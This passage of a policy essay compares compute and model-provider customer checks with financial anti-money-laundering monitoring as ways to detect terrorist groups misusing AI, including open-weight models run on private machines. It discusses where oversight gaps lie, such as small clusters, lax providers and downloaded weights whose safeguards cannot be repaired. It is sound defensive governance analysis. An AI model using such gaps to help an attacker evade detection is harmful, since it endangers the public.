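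A compute threshold low enough to catch the harmful campaigns would also catch ordinary work. Puri measured jobs such as predicting protein shapes, transcribing calls and training recommender systems, and each needed more computation than the campaigns did. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to an identity check, which lets honest customers continue. Neither measure applies to someone who already owns the machine.

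Other sellers might still notice the group. A biological attack requires materials as well as advice, and companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and orders. Goemans and colleagues point out that the US government's 2025 AI plan requires scientists with federal funding to buy DNA from companies that make these checks.

### A group that trains its own model

A provider is best placed to detect a group that trains its own model, but a terrorist group is unlikely to do so. Renting 2,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 2 dollars per chip-hour would cost about 8.6 million dollars, around twenty times the cost of the September 11 plot. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the computation used to train GPT-4. The resulting general model would probably be much worse than one the group could download free.

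A rich organisation might still want a specialised model that no company would publish. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained chemists and its own companies. The provider would check the owners of such a customer before supplying any chips, and a refusal would delay the group by months.

Specialised models can be much smaller, however. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new techniques behind two leading open-weight models on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers a cluster that size effectively undetectable. A group using so few chips could train on its own machine, where no check applies.

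The strongest proposals for controlling large training runs mainly target well-known companies, which have no reason to hide their names. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop anyone, including leading AI companies, from training models above a set amount of compute. Chips would be tracked from the factory to the user, and buyers would be checked. These measures would also catch a terrorist group with thousands of chips.

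### Where money is easier to police

Terrorist organisations move money repeatedly, and each bank transfer is another chance to notice them, but they need to download an open-weight model only once. Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*), and anyone who downloaded them can keep them. A bank can freeze an account later, but a developer can't repair the safeguards in other people's copies. The difference is smaller for the largest models, because users who rent chips to run them deal with a provider every time they pay.

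Nearly everyone who handles large sums eventually needs a bank, but many people can run a useful model without a compute provider. Running a model on a private machine is like using cash, which also avoids the check. The man in northern Lebanon who sold his furniture to buy ammunition never needed a bank. Both kinds of check miss small operations but have a better chance of catching large ones, because large amounts of cash are bulky and risky to move and thousands of chips are hard to hide. However, the models that fit on a 1,000-dollar machine keep getting better, while 1,000 dollars in cash buys about as much ammunition as it did last year.

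Governments also have less power over foreign chips than over foreign banks. Chinese banks need dollars, but Chinese data centres can increasingly do without American chips because Huawei designs alternatives and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them.

This weakens export controls more than identity checks, since Chinese law already requires cloud customers to give their real names. The bigger problem is that foreign investigators would have to ask Beijing for those names, for example if attackers in Europe had rented Huawei chips in China. Chinese companies also publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a regime without China would lack influence over those companies as well as over some of the chips.

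Finally, inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent automatically by other software. A bank can ask about a 70,000-dollar transfer because it is large, but a dangerous question to a model is about the same size as any other. Ansari adds that the user, the company that answers, the data centre and the maker of its chips may all be in different countries, so several governments could claim the right to set the rules, or none might act. He considers monitoring individual questions legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. This serious objection applies much more to reading what customers ask than to recording who they are.

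### Where compute is easier to police

Scher notes that only a handful of companies, such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, can make cutting-edge chips. Governments could therefore start a record of advanced chips at the factory, including those made in China if Beijing cooperated. Money has no similar bottleneck, because thousands of banks and informal brokers can move it.

Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, which gives auditors a total to check customer records against. Bank auditors have no such total, because nobody can calculate how much criminal money a bank should have found. But counting chips has gone badly so far. By one estimate, roughly a million restricted chips ended up in China. Counting would also do little about small attackers, because eight missing chips would go unnoticed among millions.

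A few companies own most of the rentable AI chips, so checking a suspect's name with them could cover most of the market, while a search of American banks has to cover thousands of firms. But the small providers and marketplaces outside that group are the most likely to skip the checks.

The most useful difference from banking may be in the records. Banks know the amount of a payment and who received it, but usually have to guess its purpose. Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already record how much text each request uses, because they bill for it. Model companies can also read the request, so they may see an attacker's plan in the attacker's own words. This advantage mostly disappears when the attacker rents chips instead of using a company's model.

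### Two arguments about two kinds of attack

In September 2026 Ansari argued in *Beyond Training* that financial monitoring is structurally the closest existing model for supervising inference. He considers arms control better suited to training, which takes place in a few large facilities. Inference resembles payments, because many small transactions pass through companies that the state can regulate. He draws three lessons from finance:

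- Checking customers on a very large scale is practical if the law says clearly which companies must do it.
- Regulators should be able to adjust the thresholds that trigger reports, without waiting for a new law.
- Evasion across borders needs international machinery, such as the FATF, its peer reviews and the network of financial intelligence units.

The first lesson is right about collecting names, which banks do for billions of accounts, but it overstates the results. The FATF found effective prevention by private firms in only 3 per cent of the countries it reviewed. Ansari also points out that most countries have no large training data centres to supervise, so rules on the use of models are their only effective way to influence AI. This would matter to a worldwide regime, because the FATF's reach depended on giving small countries something to enforce.

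Lee Alexander takes the opposite view in a 2026 article that Ansari discusses, arguing that efficient, highly capable open-weight models have made control through a few large suppliers partly obsolete because people can run the models in too many places. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes reaches the related conclusion that restricting access to open-weight models only moves the risk elsewhere unless governments also supervise the hardware.

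Governments have left this gap largely open. In August 2026, a new White House framework for reviewing advanced models for hacking risks did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders of open release say it also protects people. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

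Ansari and Alexander disagree less than they appear to, because they are arguing about different attacks. The comparison with finance is persuasive for an attacker who uses a company's model, and fairly persuasive for one who rents chips, since both have to deal with a firm that can keep records. Alexander's argument is about an attacker with a private machine, and it is correct for that case. Ansari agrees, writing that a model running on a customer's own machine has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". The case of a group that trains its own model also supports customer checks, but it is the least likely of the four.

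The choice between them therefore depends partly on how long it takes before a private machine can run a model with a dangerous ability. Suppose a closed model becomes the first to give a novice serious help with a mass killing. On AISI's figures, an open-weight model might match it after four to seven months, and at first users would probably need rented chips to run it. On Epoch AI's figure of a year or less for consumer hardware, it could then run on a private machine within another five to eight months. Checks at model companies would matter most in the first period, and checks on rented chips would matter most in the second. After that, neither could stop a careful attacker, though they could still help trace a careless one.

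This timetable is rough. The consumer-hardware figure dates from 2025 and concerns general ability, and models of Kimi K3's size may take longer to shrink. Even a year's delay would give governments time to strengthen other defences, such as checks on DNA orders and repairs to vulnerable software. But that time has already run out if models that now run on a desktop can provide the help an attacker needs. The 2026 comparisons don't show whether they can, because they measured scores on benchmarks and security tasks, not how much the models help a novice to kill people.
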